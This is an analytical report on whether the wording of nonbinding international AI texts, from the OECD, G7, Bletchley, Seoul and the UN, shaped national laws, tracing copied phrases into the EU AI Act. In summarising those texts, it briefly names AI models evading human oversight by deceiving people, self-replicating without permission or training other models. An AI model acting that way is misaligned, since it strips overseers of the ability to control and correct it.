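# Does the wording of nonbinding international AI texts change national policy?

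## What do these texts say about risk, and what would count as influence?

Since 2019 governments have agreed a series of nonbinding international texts on artificial intelligence (AI). The main issuers are the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries; the G7, which brings together seven large advanced economies and the European Union (EU); and the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. Governments issued further texts at AI summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. Some of these texts refer only to "risks", while one refers to catastrophe. Negotiators bargain over this wording, but it is an open question whether it later affects national laws, the mandates of the public institutes that test AI models, or what AI companies promise and do.

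Lawyers call a text of this kind soft law, meaning an agreement, declaration or code that states expectations but creates no legal duty. The notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguish Decisions, which bind every member that did not abstain, from Recommendations, which are "not legally binding" but "represent a political commitment". Governments that adhere to a Recommendation are expected to do their best to carry it out, and the OECD reports on their progress from time to time. The UN General Assembly resolutions discussed here also impose no legal duty on member states, but the Assembly can use a resolution to create bodies within the UN, and it has done so for AI.

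### The texts and their risk language

The OECD's Recommendation is the oldest of the texts and the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers adopted it in May 2019, from a draft informed by a group of more than 50 experts from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society. It contains five principles for everyone who develops or operates AI and five recommendations to governments, together called the OECD AI Principles. The OECD rewrote its definition of an "AI system" in November 2023 and revised the rest in May 2024. Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the Recommendation, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. The Principles treat risk much as a product safety regulator would. Systems should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and under a provision added in 2024, people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that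 might cause "undue harm". The named risks concern bias, human rights, privacy, labour and intellectual property.

The G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, usually called the Hiroshima code after the 2023 summit in Japan. Leaders welcomed it on 30 October 2023 in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on developers to commit to it. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* builds on the OECD Principles but is addressed to companies and laboratories, which should follow its eleven actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 thus expected law to come later, and left each jurisdiction free to choose its own approach. The dangers that the code lists for developers to test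 for include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and an event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city.

Two days later, on 1 November, 28 countries and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published as host. The signatories included the United States and China, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. The Declaration is mainly about "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its best-known sentence is about the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they also mentioned problems in keeping AI under control and in line with human intent.

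The Seoul summit produced several documents with different signatories, as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) describes. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), together with an annex on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which covers risks in more detail. It gives two examples of a severe risk: a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, such as by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. Sixteen companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.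 According to the UK government's summary, each company would publish the point at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model at all. More organisations had signed by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Three UN texts are relevant here. The General Assembly adopted the first, resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote on 21 March 2024. According to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), the United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states backed it. The resolution covers only non-military AI and is chiefly about development: closing digital divides, building capacity in poorer countries and protecting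 human rights. In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, whose fifth objective, on AI, commits members to a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. The Assembly created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and write one report a year. The Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

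| Text | Who agreed it | Strongest phrase on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, May 2019, revised May 2024 | OECD members and other adherents, now 47 | "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
| G7 Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 leaders, with the EU | "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; later New Zealand | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
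| UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, March 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors" |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | "broad range of risks" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks" |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | All UN members, without a vote | "opportunities and risks" |
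| UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | All UN members, without a vote | "opportunities, risks and impacts" |

Nothing in the OECD or UN texts on AI is comparable to the Bletchley phrase. The nearest thing is in the United Nations' *Pact for the Future*, the longer document to which the Compact is an annex. Heads of state wrote there that they were "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks", but the passage is about the state of the world in general, and it singles out climate change and does not mention AI. When the Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, the US ambassador called the challenges of AI "existential", according to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*, but the word does not appear in the resolution, which the US had led. The drafters may never have considered it, since a resolution about sustainable development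 has a different subject from a declaration about frontier models, so the mild UN wording does not necessarily mean that those who wanted something stronger were defeated.

"Stronger" is also ambiguous, because a text can name a larger harm or be more specific about what to test. The Bletchley phrase describes the largest harm, but the signatories attached no particular duty to it. They agreed on an agenda "to inform action at the national and international levels" and accepted that national approaches might differ. The harm in the Hiroshima code is smaller, affecting a city at most, but it appears in a list of things that developers should test for. The ministers in Seoul used "severe" instead of "catastrophic", specified the kinds of capability they had in mind, and planned to work out thresholds before the next summit in France. Bletchley is the strongest of the three texts on the size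 of the harm, but the Seoul statement is arguably more useful to an official who has to write a testing programme.

### Sequence, process and wording

People who credit an international text with changing policy may be making different claims. The weakest is that policy followed the text. The OECD (2024), in a report to its own ministers on how governments had carried out the Principles, noted that only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017 and that 41 adherents had one by January 2024. The Principles came out in between. One would expect this sequence if the Principles had prompted the strategies, but also if governments had simply become interested in AI, as a few evidently had by 2017.

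A more demanding claim is that the process mattered, meaning that the negotiation, the meeting or the follow-up body made a difference whatever the text says. Resolution 79/325 can clearly work only in this way, because its language on risk is strictly neutral. If it changes what ministries do, the reason will be its panel of 40 scientists, their annual report and the yearly meeting where they present it to governments. Summits can have similar effects. Officials meet their counterparts, the host government wants something to announce, and a minister who must speak in front of 27 others asks the department what the country is doing.

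The claim that the wording mattered is the narrowest and the hardest to establish. The effect of the wording is the difference in policy made by using these words rather than others in the same text. Suppose the 28 countries had held the same summit at Bletchley, with the same companies and the same plans for further summits, but had written "serious harm" instead of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". If their later laws and institutes would have been the same, the wording had no effect, even if the summit did. The effect of the process is the difference in policy between holding a summit with a bland communiqué and holding no summit.

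The two effects can overlap. The Seoul ministers chose the term "severe risks" and then agreed to look for the thresholds at which a risk becomes severe, so a phrase in the text set the topic of later work. The clause that founds the UN panel is also, strictly speaking, wording. But the dispute is about descriptions of danger, and for those the two effects can usually be separated by asking whether officials needed the description to do what they did.

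### Why a match between text and law can mislead

An international text and a national policy may have a common cause, an outside event or actor that produced both, so that one seems to have caused the other. The obvious candidate is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Eleven months later, the G7 leaders singled out "foundation models and generative AI" in the statement that welcomed the Hiroshima code. The OECD cited the rise of the same technology, including chatbots, as part of the background to its 2024 revision. Legislators had also been following the news about it. If a parliament passed rules on generative AI in 2024 that resembled the Hiroshima code, both might be responses to ChatGPT, and the rules might have been the same without the code.

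A claim that a text and a policy share a common cause needs its dates checked as carefully as a claim of influence does. Our Future Agenda's *Download on the Global Digital Compact* lists company self-regulation and the EU's AI Act among the attempts at rule-making since ChatGPT came out. But the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot explain why there was a bill, though it may well explain why the final law has provisions on general-purpose models.

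The other obstacle is reverse influence, where a government writes its existing policy into the international text. The United Kingdom did this at Bletchley. *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's press release of 1 November, says that the agreement to support a network of safety research "builds on" the Prime Minister's announcement, a week earlier, of a British AI Safety Institute. The passage on developers' responsibilities likewise built on guidance for companies that the government had announced that same week. A researcher who credited the November 2023 declaration with creating the British institute at work in 2024 would have the order wrong. Similarly, when signatories of the Seoul Declaration supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand safety institutes, they were recording existing policy rather than prompting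 new policy, at least for the governments that already had an institute.

### Ranking the evidence

Shared themes are the weakest kind of evidence of influence. The OECD mapped national AI strategies against its Principles and found that most cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, research funding and skills. Almost any national AI strategy would probably cover these. Such broad themes are open to both problems just described, and an observer who looks for them will find them even in countries where no official has read the OECD text.

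Explicit citation is better evidence of influence, because it at least shows that officials knew of the text. Japan, for example, referred to the OECD Principles in major government initiatives. But a ministry may decide on a policy for domestic reasons and then cite an international standard to make the policy look respectable, or because the template for such documents has a paragraph on international context. A citation of the whole text also doesn't show whether a particular phrase in it had any effect.

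If a distinctive phrase appears in an international text and later, in the same or nearly the same words, in a law, someone probably copied it, and the dates show in which direction. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" is too common to trace this way. It appears in the Hiroshima code, in resolution 78/265 and in the Seoul Declaration, so finding it in a national strategy doesn't identify a source. The description of an event that could affect "up to an entire city" is unusual enough to trace, and EU lawmakers put it in a recital of the AI Act, one of the numbered preamble paragraphs that guide interpretation but impose no duty. Publication dates can mislead, however, when the same officials work on both documents and pass drafts between them. Copying is also weak evidence that a text changed policy, because drafters borrow convenient language for things they have already decided to do.

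Testimony from drafters can fill that gap, because they can say where a phrase came from, what the alternatives were and whether the choice mattered. In one small example, the OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, changing "real" to "physical" in the phrase about the environments that AI can influence. It gives "alignment with other international processes" as one of its reasons. Comparing texts would not have revealed that motive, and in this case the influence came from outside the OECD. But people who testify often have an interest in the answer. Hosts praise their summits, and an organisation that reviews its own standard, relying partly on what national officials report to it, is likely to find the standard useful. Testimony is therefore most credible when it goes against the interest of the person giving it.

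The strongest comparison is with governments that did not sign, because only it helps show what would have happened without the text. If signatories and comparable non-signatories adopt the same policies at the same time, the text probably added little. China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, where it attended the ministers' meeting without joining the agreements (MLex, 2024). Brazil and Ireland also signed the 2023 text, which refers to "catastrophic" harm, but not the 2024 statement on "severe risks", while Mexico signed only the 2024 statement. These cases are few and hard to interpret. Ireland, for instance, falls under EU law whether or not its own minister signs, and governments that choose to sign may be those that already intended to act. The UN texts allow no such comparison, because the General Assembly adopted all three without a vote and with the backing of every member state.

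Even a good comparison of this sort would measure the effect of signing, including the meeting and the follow-up as well as the wording. A copied phrase links a policy to the wording, but the policy might have been the same without it. To show that risk language changed policy, a researcher would want both a traceable phrase and some indication, from drafters or from governments that worked with other wording, that a milder phrase would have led to a different decision.

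## What have national laws and strategies taken from OECD and UN texts?

Lawmakers have copied the definition of an "AI system" in the OECD's AI Recommendation almost word for word. A law on AI has to state what it applies to, and the OECD had a definition ready in 2019, when few legislatures had tried to write one. The European Union, the Council of Europe, the US Congress and the state of Colorado have since used versions of it. The definition does not mention risk, so its spread shows only that words from a nonbinding text can end up in binding law. It is harder to establish whether the OECD's principles, or any UN text, reached national policy in the same way.

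### A definition with several authors

The OECD's 2019 definition described an AI system as a machine-based system that pursued objectives set by humans and made predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting its surroundings. The OECD Council adopted a new version on 8 November 2023. The objectives could now be "explicit or implicit", and the system "infers" from its input how to produce outputs. The OECD added "content" to the outputs to make clear that the definition included generative AI, and it added a second sentence saying that systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment. EU negotiators were then in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act and reached political agreement in December. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, a short legal notice, reported that the EU was expected to adopt the new wording.

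Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, but moves autonomy and adaptiveness to the front of the sentence. The reason, according to a recital, is that the definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations". But earlier drafts of the Act show that the OECD also borrowed from the EU.

| Text | The system's objectives | What the system does | What it influences |
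|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "real or virtual environments" |
| European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | "human-defined objectives" | "generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "the environments they interact with" |
| EU member governments' position, December 2022 | "a given set of objectives" | "infers how to achieve" them and produces outputs, including content | "the environments with which the AI system interacts" |
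| European Parliament's position, June 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| OECD, November 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "infers" how to generate outputs, including content | "physical or virtual environments" |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1), 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "infers" how to generate outputs, including content | "physical or virtual environments" |
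| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "infers" how to generate outputs, including content | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | "any explicit or implicit objective" | "infers" how to generate outputs, including content | "physical or virtual environments" |

The Commission evidently started from the OECD's 2019 text, since it kept the phrase about human-defined objectives. It then added "content" more than two years before the OECD did. The member governments used "infers" eleven months before the OECD, and the Parliament used "explicit or implicit" and "physical or virtual" five months before. The OECD said it used "physical" to align with other international processes, which fits this sequence. Still, the same governments sit in both bodies, and OECD drafts may have circulated among officials well before November, so the public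 dates do not settle who wrote each phrase first. At a minimum, the OECD gave the Parliament and the member governments a complete text that both could accept without either conceding to the other.

*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook of legal definitions from the policy programme Aspen Digital, lists Article 3(1) among the texts that use the OECD's 2019 definition. The article's wording and the OECD's own account both suggest that it follows the 2023 version instead. The handbook also lists Canada's directive on automated decision-making, but the definition it quotes from that directive is quite different and covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers". Lists of this kind tend to overstate influence because they count any official document that resembles or refers to the OECD's work.

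The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says the convention's definition of an AI system is "drawn from" the OECD's revision of 8 November 2023, citing the quality of the OECD's work and the need to harmonise terms so that states can apply different AI instruments consistently. The negotiators also took their account of an AI system's life cycle from the OECD, which noted that this was a revision it had proposed but not yet adopted. According to the commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories included the EU, the United States, Canada and Japan, but no state had ratified the treaty when the commentary was written.

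### The definition in American law

In the United States, the OECD's definition of AI is one of several that lawmakers use. Adams and colleagues sort legal definitions of AI into four families and find that existing and proposed laws almost always use a variant of one of them. The oldest family comes from a 2018 defence act and consists of five overlapping definitions, one of which covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". The second is based on the OECD's definition. The third comes from the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that never passed, and covers any computational process that makes or supports decisions affecting consumers, including processes that engineers would not call AI. The fourth comes from the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models.

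Congress adopted the OECD's wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which took effect in January 2021. The first sentence of the Act's definition of AI is almost identical to the OECD's 2019 wording. Presidents of both parties, Biden and Trump, used the definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. But Congress has not updated it to match the OECD's revision. As Adams and colleagues point out, the federal definition still refers to "human-defined objectives" and does not mention generated content. Some federal documents, including a 2025 White House budget office memorandum on agencies' use of AI, still refer to the 2018 defence definition. Congress seems to have adopted the OECD's text because it was convenient, without feeling obliged to follow later revisions.

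Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 uses the newer wording, but the handbook's contributors disagree about where it came from. One traces it to the OECD's revision, another to the EU's draft and to the risk framework of the US standards agency, NIST. Comparing the texts cannot show whether Colorado. drew on the OECD version or the final EU version, because the two share every phrase that Colorado used. Colorado later postponed the Act, which had not taken effect when the handbook appeared in March 2026. By November 2025, several other states had passed laws with an OECD-style definition.

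Good drafting is probably not the main reason for this success. Margaret Mitchell, a machine learning researcher who wrote the handbook's entry on the 2023 version, calls it "stunningly unclear". She thinks "infers" suggests a mind and does not fit older systems that follow fixed rules, and that the definition as a whole would cover a conventional weather forecast based on physics equations. She knows of no industry practitioners who use it. Companies' lobbyists still like it. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, recommended the OECD definition to Korean legislators in 2023. A firm that sells in many countries benefits if they all regulate the same thing, even under a flawed definition. The Council of Europe gave a similar reason.

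Mitchell's examples also show that the choice of words has legal consequences. A law that covers systems which "infer" may leave out a rule-based program that a law on "automated decision systems" would include. Other wording would therefore have given some laws a different scope, though the size of this effect varies. The EU had nearly all the elements in its own drafts and would probably have arrived at something similar without the OECD. Congress in 2020 had only the defence definition as a statutory model, so the OECD text probably made more difference there.

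### The OECD's account of its own influence

Countries have also drawn on the Principles themselves, but more loosely. In its 2024 report to ministers, the OECD said Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye had built the Principles into their national AI strategies. Denmark and Ireland had used them in guidelines for the public sector, and Mexico in advice on personal data. The British government based the cross-sector principles of its 2023 white paper on them, and the Israeli government drew on them for its draft policy. Canada's government described its proposed AI and Data Act as aligned with the Principles, but also with the EU's proposal and the NIST framework. The bill later lapsed. Most of these documents are nonbinding. The British and Israeli principles, for example, left existing regulators to decide what to do in each sector.

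The OECD has a stake in whether its Principles appear influential, and to some extent its sources do too. National officials report their AI policies to it twice a year, and for the 2024 report it also sent a questionnaire to the delegates on its AI working party. These people know the Principles well and work with the OECD on them as part of their job, so they are not a neutral sample of the officials who write AI policy.

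The OECD's method also allows almost any AI policy to count. By January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, including 850 initiatives from adherents and the EU. The OECD assigned initiatives to whichever principle they related to, with more than 300 under inclusive growth and sustainability and about 400 under the digital ecosystem. The report's examples of transparency include a French law on the algorithms that public bodies use and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, both from 2016, three years before the Principles. Under safety, the OECD listed laws that define when self-driving cars may use public roads, which countries with car industries would presumably have needed even without the Principles. These examples show only that government policies are consistent with the Principles.

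The complaints in the report are more informative than the praise, since the OECD had little reason to publicize them. Some governments said the Principles were so general that they struggled to turn them into practical measures. Several said the Principles were not enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation, and others asked for detailed guidance, technical standards or help with drafting. These complaints suggest why the definition was adopted more widely than the rest of the Recommendation. Drafters can copy a definition into a bill, but to legislate for a principle such as accountability they still have to work out nearly all the rules themselves.

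### Strategies that resemble one another

National AI strategies have become more alike in some respects, as they should have if governments had drawn heavily on the same international text. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for strategies in 205 UN member and non-member states and found 95 countries with one by the end of 2025. They read 74 strategy documents that were public and in English, including updates of earlier ones, and recorded which goals, approaches and principles each contained. Support for national AI research appeared in 71 documents, a commitment to ethical use in 68, the aim of building national capacity in 61, and the aim of becoming a leader in AI in 59.

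Governments agreed much less on other things. Only 23 strategies made human rights a goal, fewer than 35 included respect for human dignity or diversity and inclusion among their principles, and fewer than 30 focused on legislation or encouraged public consultation. These counts seem to conflict with the OECD's finding that most strategies focus on "human-centred values and fairness". The difference may arise because the OECD's category is broad enough to cover almost any passage on ethics, while Faveri and Bhasin counted specific commitments. If so, governments have widely adopted the ethical vocabulary, but fewer have adopted the particular values the OECD lists under it.

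The timing also suggests that the OECD had less influence than the overall resemblance might imply. Eight of the 74 strategies date from 2017 and 2018, before the Principles existed. Only three of the 74 lack support for research, so at least five of those eight included it. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that the first countries to publish, Canada, China and Finland, set the language that later governments adopted. Countries also wrote strategies without adhering to the Recommendation. It had at most 47 adherents, so at least 48 of the 95 countries with a strategy had not adhered. However, the text also reached large non-adherents such as China and India through the G20, which endorsed principles based on the OECD's in June 2019, so comparing adherents with non-adherents does not isolate the OECD's influence.

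Of the 74 strategies, 18 were published in 2019, more than in any other year. The OECD adopted its Principles that May, but European governments had another reason to publish, because the European Commission had encouraged member states in 2018 to produce national strategies by mid-2019. In *Discursive framing and organizational venues*, af Malmborg and Trondal (2023) examined the Commission's influence in the Nordic countries through a systematic search for policy documents, content analysis and interviews with well-placed informants. They found that central ideas from the EU's discussion of AI had entered Nordic public documents to different degrees. They attribute the differences to each country's administrative capacities, which filtered the EU's ideas.

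Faveri and Bhasin found something similar when they compared national strategies with regional ones. EU members' strategies resembled the Commission's on economic aims and regulation but gave less attention to diversity and inclusion. The closest match was in Africa, where national strategies followed the African Union's on nearly every element. Faveri and Bhasin suspect that governments with few AI specialists used the continental strategy as a template, though they did not test this. If they are right, nonbinding texts have the most influence on the content of policy in governments with the fewest specialists to write it.

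A third study, *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, published in July 2026 by Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, used an event study to compare countries before and after they adopted their first national AI strategy. Countries that had not yet adopted one served as a comparison. The outcomes, measured from 2019 to 2023, included broadband access and a UN index of digital government. The estimated effects were small and statistically uncertain, and the researchers do not treat any of their results as causal. Five years is a short period for such outcomes. The UN index also comes out only every second year, and the researchers carried each value forward to fill the gap, which leaves few real changes to detect.

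None of these studies can separate the OECD's influence from a shared fashion for AI strategies. Faveri and Bhasin measured similarity and left its causes to later research. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues tested whether strategies have effects, so even a large estimate would not have shown where the strategies came from. The Nordic study comes closest because it traced particular ideas from a known source and asked officials about them, but that source was the EU, which has money and legal powers that the OECD lacks. A test of the OECD's influence would need the same method, preferably with some countries whose officials had little contact with the OECD.

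### The UN texts came later

The General Assembly adopted its first AI resolution on 21 March 2024, too late to influence much of the law and strategy considered here. The European Parliament had approved the AI Act eight days earlier, and the Council of Europe's negotiators had finished their convention in the middle of that month. Of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read, 57 date from 2023 or before. The Global Digital Compact and the resolution on the scientific panel came later still, so any effect the Assembly's texts have had on national policy would have to appear in laws and strategies from roughly the last two years.

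In November 2021, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its nonbinding Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe lists it among the instruments its negotiators took into account, and UNESCO took part in the talks as an observer. The Recommendation describes AI systems as technologies with "a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks". The negotiators therefore had two international descriptions available, and they chose the OECD's. Adams and colleagues also do not list UNESCO's description as the source of any of their four families of definitions.

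UNESCO's influence on the ethical content of national strategies is harder to judge. A 2024 strategy that promises ethical AI might owe something to the Recommendation, but such promises were already standard by then. Faveri and Bhasin's set contains 35 strategies from 2017 to 2020. Only six strategies in the whole set lack a commitment to ethical use, so at least 29 of those 35 made one before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. Governments have been least consistent in taking up the themes that UNESCO and the General Assembly emphasize most, such as human rights, dignity and inclusion.

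This does not rule out an effect in particular countries. Given the African result, an effect seems more likely to appear in recent strategies from governments with small AI teams. Their officials may find the General Assembly's resolution, which stresses building capacity, more relevant than a text negotiated among wealthy countries.

### Where the severe risks went

The laws and strategies that drew on OECD texts took very little language about severe risk from them, partly because the texts contained little. Colorado's legislators, for instance, used the OECD's definition in a law about discrimination, where "high-risk" systems are those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Faveri and Bhasin built their categories from what they found in national strategies, and severe risk was too rare or too recent to appear among them. They say future researchers should add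 AI safety frameworks. Even national security was a goal in only 15 of the 74 strategies, although some governments deal with it in separate ones.

The Council of Europe's convention is a better test, because its negotiators did have stronger language available. The explanatory report says that elements of the Bletchley Declaration "inspired" the negotiations. Yet the dangers it lists are discrimination, gender inequality, harm to democratic processes, loss of dignity and autonomy, and the use of AI by repressive states, and they do not include catastrophe. The most likely explanation is the organisation's mandate, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The negotiators took from the Declaration what fitted a treaty on those subjects, and a stronger phrase in it would probably not have changed the list.

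When the OECD proposed what became the 2024 provision on overriding, repairing or shutting down AI systems, it cited discussions about humans losing control of AI, which it called a key topic at the Bletchley summit. This is unusually direct evidence that a summit affected another international text. But the provision is worded more broadly. It covers systems that risk "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour", which would apply equally to a faulty chatbot. The OECD also cited those discussions rather than the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about catastrophic harm, so the summit process seems to have influenced the provision more than the Declaration's wording did.

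Governments' own priorities may help explain the mild language. The OECD asked countries in a questionnaire to pick the five main risks of generative AI from a prepared list, and disinformation and threats to cybersecurity ranked highest. Only seven of the 46 adherents answered that question, though the OECD presents the result as the view of most adherents. Seventeen answered the matching question about opportunities. One government did say that more work was needed on the risks from frontier systems. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act goes further and describes large-scale dangers, but its wording most closely matches the G7's Hiroshima code.

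## Did G7 and Bletchley risk language enter the EU AI Act?

EU lawmakers copied language from both the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration into recital 110 of the AI Act, including some typing errors. The recital gives examples of "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. A leaked draft from the last week of negotiations contains an early version of the recital, so researchers can trace the copying unusually closely. The effect of the copied words is less clear, because a recital imposes no duty and negotiators were already discussing the main duties on developers before the list of risks appeared.

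The G7 code of conduct's list of risks is an expanded version of one in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a set of voluntary commitments that several AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The companies promised to "red-team" their most powerful new models, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it could do, and to give significant attention to five kinds of risk. They intended the promises to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. The administration promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct, and the G7 published such a code three months later.

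The earliest known EU version is in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, a draft of 6 December 2023.

| Risk | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, 30 October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | EU compromise draft, 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Same words as Bletchley |
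| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Adds nuclear weapons and "non-state actors" | "biotechnology" | Same as the code, without "non-state actors" |
| Hacking | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | "enable" replaces "aid" | "cybersecurity" | Same as the code, without its note on defensive uses |
| Physical systems | "the capacity to control physical systems" | Adds "interfere with critical infrastructure" | Not mentioned | Same as the code |
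| Self-copying models | "make copies of themselves" | Adds "training other models" | Not mentioned | Same as the code |
| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | Adds breaches of law, including on privacy | "bias mitigation" | Keeps bias, drops breaches of law |
| Disinformation | Not mentioned | "the facilitation of disinformation" | "disinformation" | Same as the code |
| Chain reaction | Not mentioned | "up to an entire city" | Not mentioned | Same as the code |
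| Catastrophe | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned |

### Copied errors

The entry on weapons shows most clearly how the wording reached the EU Act. The White House text describes the danger that AI could lower the barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7's drafters dropped the comma after "design", and the resulting phrase, "design acquisition", appears in both the EU draft and the final law. The G7 code also refers to harm across "an entire domain activity", presumably meaning a domain of activity, and the EU text repeats this. Two groups of drafters would hardly make both mistakes independently, so the EU negotiators must have worked from the G7 text, or a draft of it, and not directly from the White House text.

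The G7's additions to the White House list support the same conclusion, because all of them appear in the recital. The G7 mostly passed on American language about weapons, hacking, control of physical systems and self-replication, but it added nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure and models that train other models. It also wrote new entries on disinformation, on threats to democratic values and human rights, and on the chain reaction, which is the most dramatic item in the recital.

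The EU negotiators dropped the G7's reference to AI that violates privacy and data protection law, perhaps because the EU already had such a law and an authority in every member state to enforce it. They also dropped a reminder that hacking capabilities can be useful for defence, which the G7 had copied word for word from the White House. Neither omission seems to have had any legal effect.

The Bletchley Declaration supplied the opening of the list. Its signatories saw substantial risks in "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the recital repeats this wording exactly. Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend, a subject the White House commitments and the Hiroshima code do not cover. The Declaration's phrase about catastrophic harm comes three sentences later in the same paragraph. The negotiators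 must have seen it, so they presumably chose not to use it, though their reasons are unknown.

The final wording, in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, differs only slightly from the draft. In both, lawmakers attribute the list to "international approaches" without naming any. The draft has the phrase "international approaches such have so far identified". The stray "such" looks like part of a "such as" that someone deleted along with the names after it, which would mean an earlier version cited its sources, but it may just be a typo. The draft also mentions the need to "devote attention" to these risks, which is the G7's verb, while the final law has "pay attention".

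### A late addition

The list probably entered the Act in the last days of negotiation. In their fourth round of political talks, Parliament, the member governments and the Commission had failed to agree on rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 28 November, contains the compromise that Spain, which chaired the member governments' side, proposed for the fifth round. The compromise defines a systemic risk by the potential for serious harm to "products, capital and services" and to society, with no list of examples beside the definition. Eight days later, the leaked draft had a new definition with the list directly below it.

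Someone may have drafted the list earlier and kept it out of the November note. The December draft marks its changes against a second version of a Commission proposal, so negotiators had at least one other text. A separate note from the Council of the EU (2023) mentions six technical meetings with Parliament since the fourth round, as well as "numerous informal contacts". The draft appears to be authentic. The Reuters report *EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation* (Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo, 2023) described a leaked proposal with a similar exemption for open-source models, circulating among lawmakers on the morning of 7 December. The same day, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed news of a provisional agreement on these rules.

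Time pressure may explain the copying. The fifth round began at 3 p.m. on 6 December, and according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, negotiators had reached agreement on foundation models within 22 hours. The EU, France, Germany and Italy had all approved the G7's language five weeks earlier. The EU, Spain and five other member states had also signed at Bletchley. Wording that so many of the parties had already accepted would have been easy to agree on quickly.

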